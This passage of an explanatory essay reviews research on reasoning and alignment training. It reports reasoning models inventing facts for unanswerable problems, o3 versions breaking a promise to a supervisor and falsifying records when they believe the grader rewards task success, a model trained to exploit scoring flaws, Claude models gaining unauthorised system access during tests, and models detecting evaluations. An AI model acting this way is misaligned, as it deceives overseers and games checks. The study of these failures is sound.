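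The researchers also made unanswerable questions by deleting the beginnings of mathematics and science problems. To take an invented example, "A shop has 40 kettles and sells 12 a day. How many are left after two days?" would become "How many are left after two days?"

Two reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable problems 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were based on. Both had learned to reason by training on traces from stronger models, so training on worked reasoning seems to have weakened a good habit. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy. The models often invented the missing facts and then used them to solve the problem. When the researchers let one of the models think for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but became no better at declining the unanswerable ones, and on one set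 it became worse.

The traces did contain more doubt than the final answers. A model might write that a quantity was missing and then state a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but their output often doesn't reflect it. However, doubt in a trace is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the traces as declining to answer, false alarms rose, especially for a model trained in a way that encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, whose traces contained doubt about many questions it could answer.

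The likely cause is what the training rewarded. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released versions from several stages of training, so the researchers could compare the stages. Fine-tuning on example conversations and on preferences mostly made the models better at declining to answer, except when the question left out a fact. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them worse at it. Such problems always have an answer, so a model that says "there isn't enough information" never earns the reward. The traces that reasoning models imitate usually come from similar problems, so they also end in an answer.

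This result seems to conflict with the one about calibration, but the two studies gave models different tasks. Yoon and colleagues used questions that had answers and told the models to state their confidence. Even then, some of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, and the researchers had to insert a sentence that began the assessment. Kirichenko and colleagues gave no such instruction, so a model had to detect a problem without being prompted. Models trained to reason may therefore be better at judging their uncertainty when asked, without having the habit of raising it.

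Instructions describing when a model shouldn't answer also helped here. Both ordinary and reasoning models declined more of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declined few additional answerable ones. The instructions partly corrected a fault that training on reasoning had made worse, at least while they were in the prompt.

The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers could change this behaviour by including unanswerable problems in training and rewarding models that identify them. Writers of reasoning stories could similarly include endings in which the character correctly concludes that she can't tell.

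### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A habit could also depend on what a model expects from the system that scores it. A student may show every step in her homework because she finds it useful, or because the teacher gives marks for it. Her homework would look the same either way unless the teacher stopped giving those marks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to create that difference. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set stated that the grader in reinforcement learning rewards a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other set stated the reverse. The researchers then measured

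gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how often a copy uses the style if it believes the grader wants it, and *r*₂ is how often the other copy uses it. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a single run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On coding style, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less, so the model seems to have become more sensitive to graders in particular.

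The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needs that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
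| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who saw only the later version's 9% would have thought it was the most honest of the four copies. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying records.

The paper behind that post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they contained so much about honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers knew. For example, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

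This doesn't show that the released o3 broke promises in the same way, since it had further training. The researchers also didn't test reasoning habits, but the same method would work for those. One copy of a model could be told that graders reward careful checking and users prefer quick answers, and another could be told the reverse. If only the first copy checked its work, the habit would depend on what the model was told graders reward.

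### Why laboratory results can look better

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement about a company's own models, and the company has good reason to want such training to work.

Other results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice about users' dilemmas improved a model's conduct in very different tests, and that the effects of training on constitution documents lasted through some later training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve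 its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

Both kinds of result can be true, because an average can hide a failure in an unusual context. Suppose that training reduces a fault to 1% of ordinary conversations but leaves it at 40% in a rare kind that makes up one conversation in a hundred (invented numbers). The overall rate is

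0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 1.4%

which looks like a success. It will not look like one to somebody whose job is to investigate the rare kind. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study also worked on problems that researchers had already described and could measure, while a developer has to worry about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Højmark and colleagues' work suggests another explanation. A model that acts to please its grader and a model that acts on its developers' aims will both do well on a test that rewards good conduct. The later training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment also rewarded the conduct the documents had taught, whereas the reinforcement learning in the o3 run rewarded success at tasks, which can conflict with honesty.

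In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, which means finding arguments for what one already wants to do, as Nadia did when she looked for a flaw in the survey so that she could keep the Brook. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but those safeguards aren't meant to teach a model to weigh its reasons fairly. We can't tell from the incidents whether Claude's character training had reduced motivated reasoning, because nobody knows how often it would have occurred without that training.

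### Watching a model that may know it is being watched

The same difficulty affects every observation of a finished model. Claude, for example, was trained on millions of stories and worked solutions, on documents about its constitution, and with several kinds of reinforcement learning. If it reasons well, no one can tell from its answers which of these was responsible. Comparing versions from different stages of training, as in the studies of Tülu 3 and o3, can trace a change to one stage, but tracing it to one kind of text within that stage requires an experiment that adds or removes that text.

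Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a grader's preference, and the model treated the preference as a trap and did what the user wanted. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of through the prompt.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unwritten suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't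 written so. Because a description can help the second model reconstruct the activity and still mislead a human reader, the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

A model that recognises a famous puzzle about sample size may take more care over it than over a customer's question about kettles. To avoid this problem in people, Fong and colleagues telephoned students at home and presented the test as a survey about sport. A similar test for a model would put the kettle question in the middle of a long, ordinary conversation about redecorating a kitchen, where nothing suggests that anyone is interested in how the model reasons.
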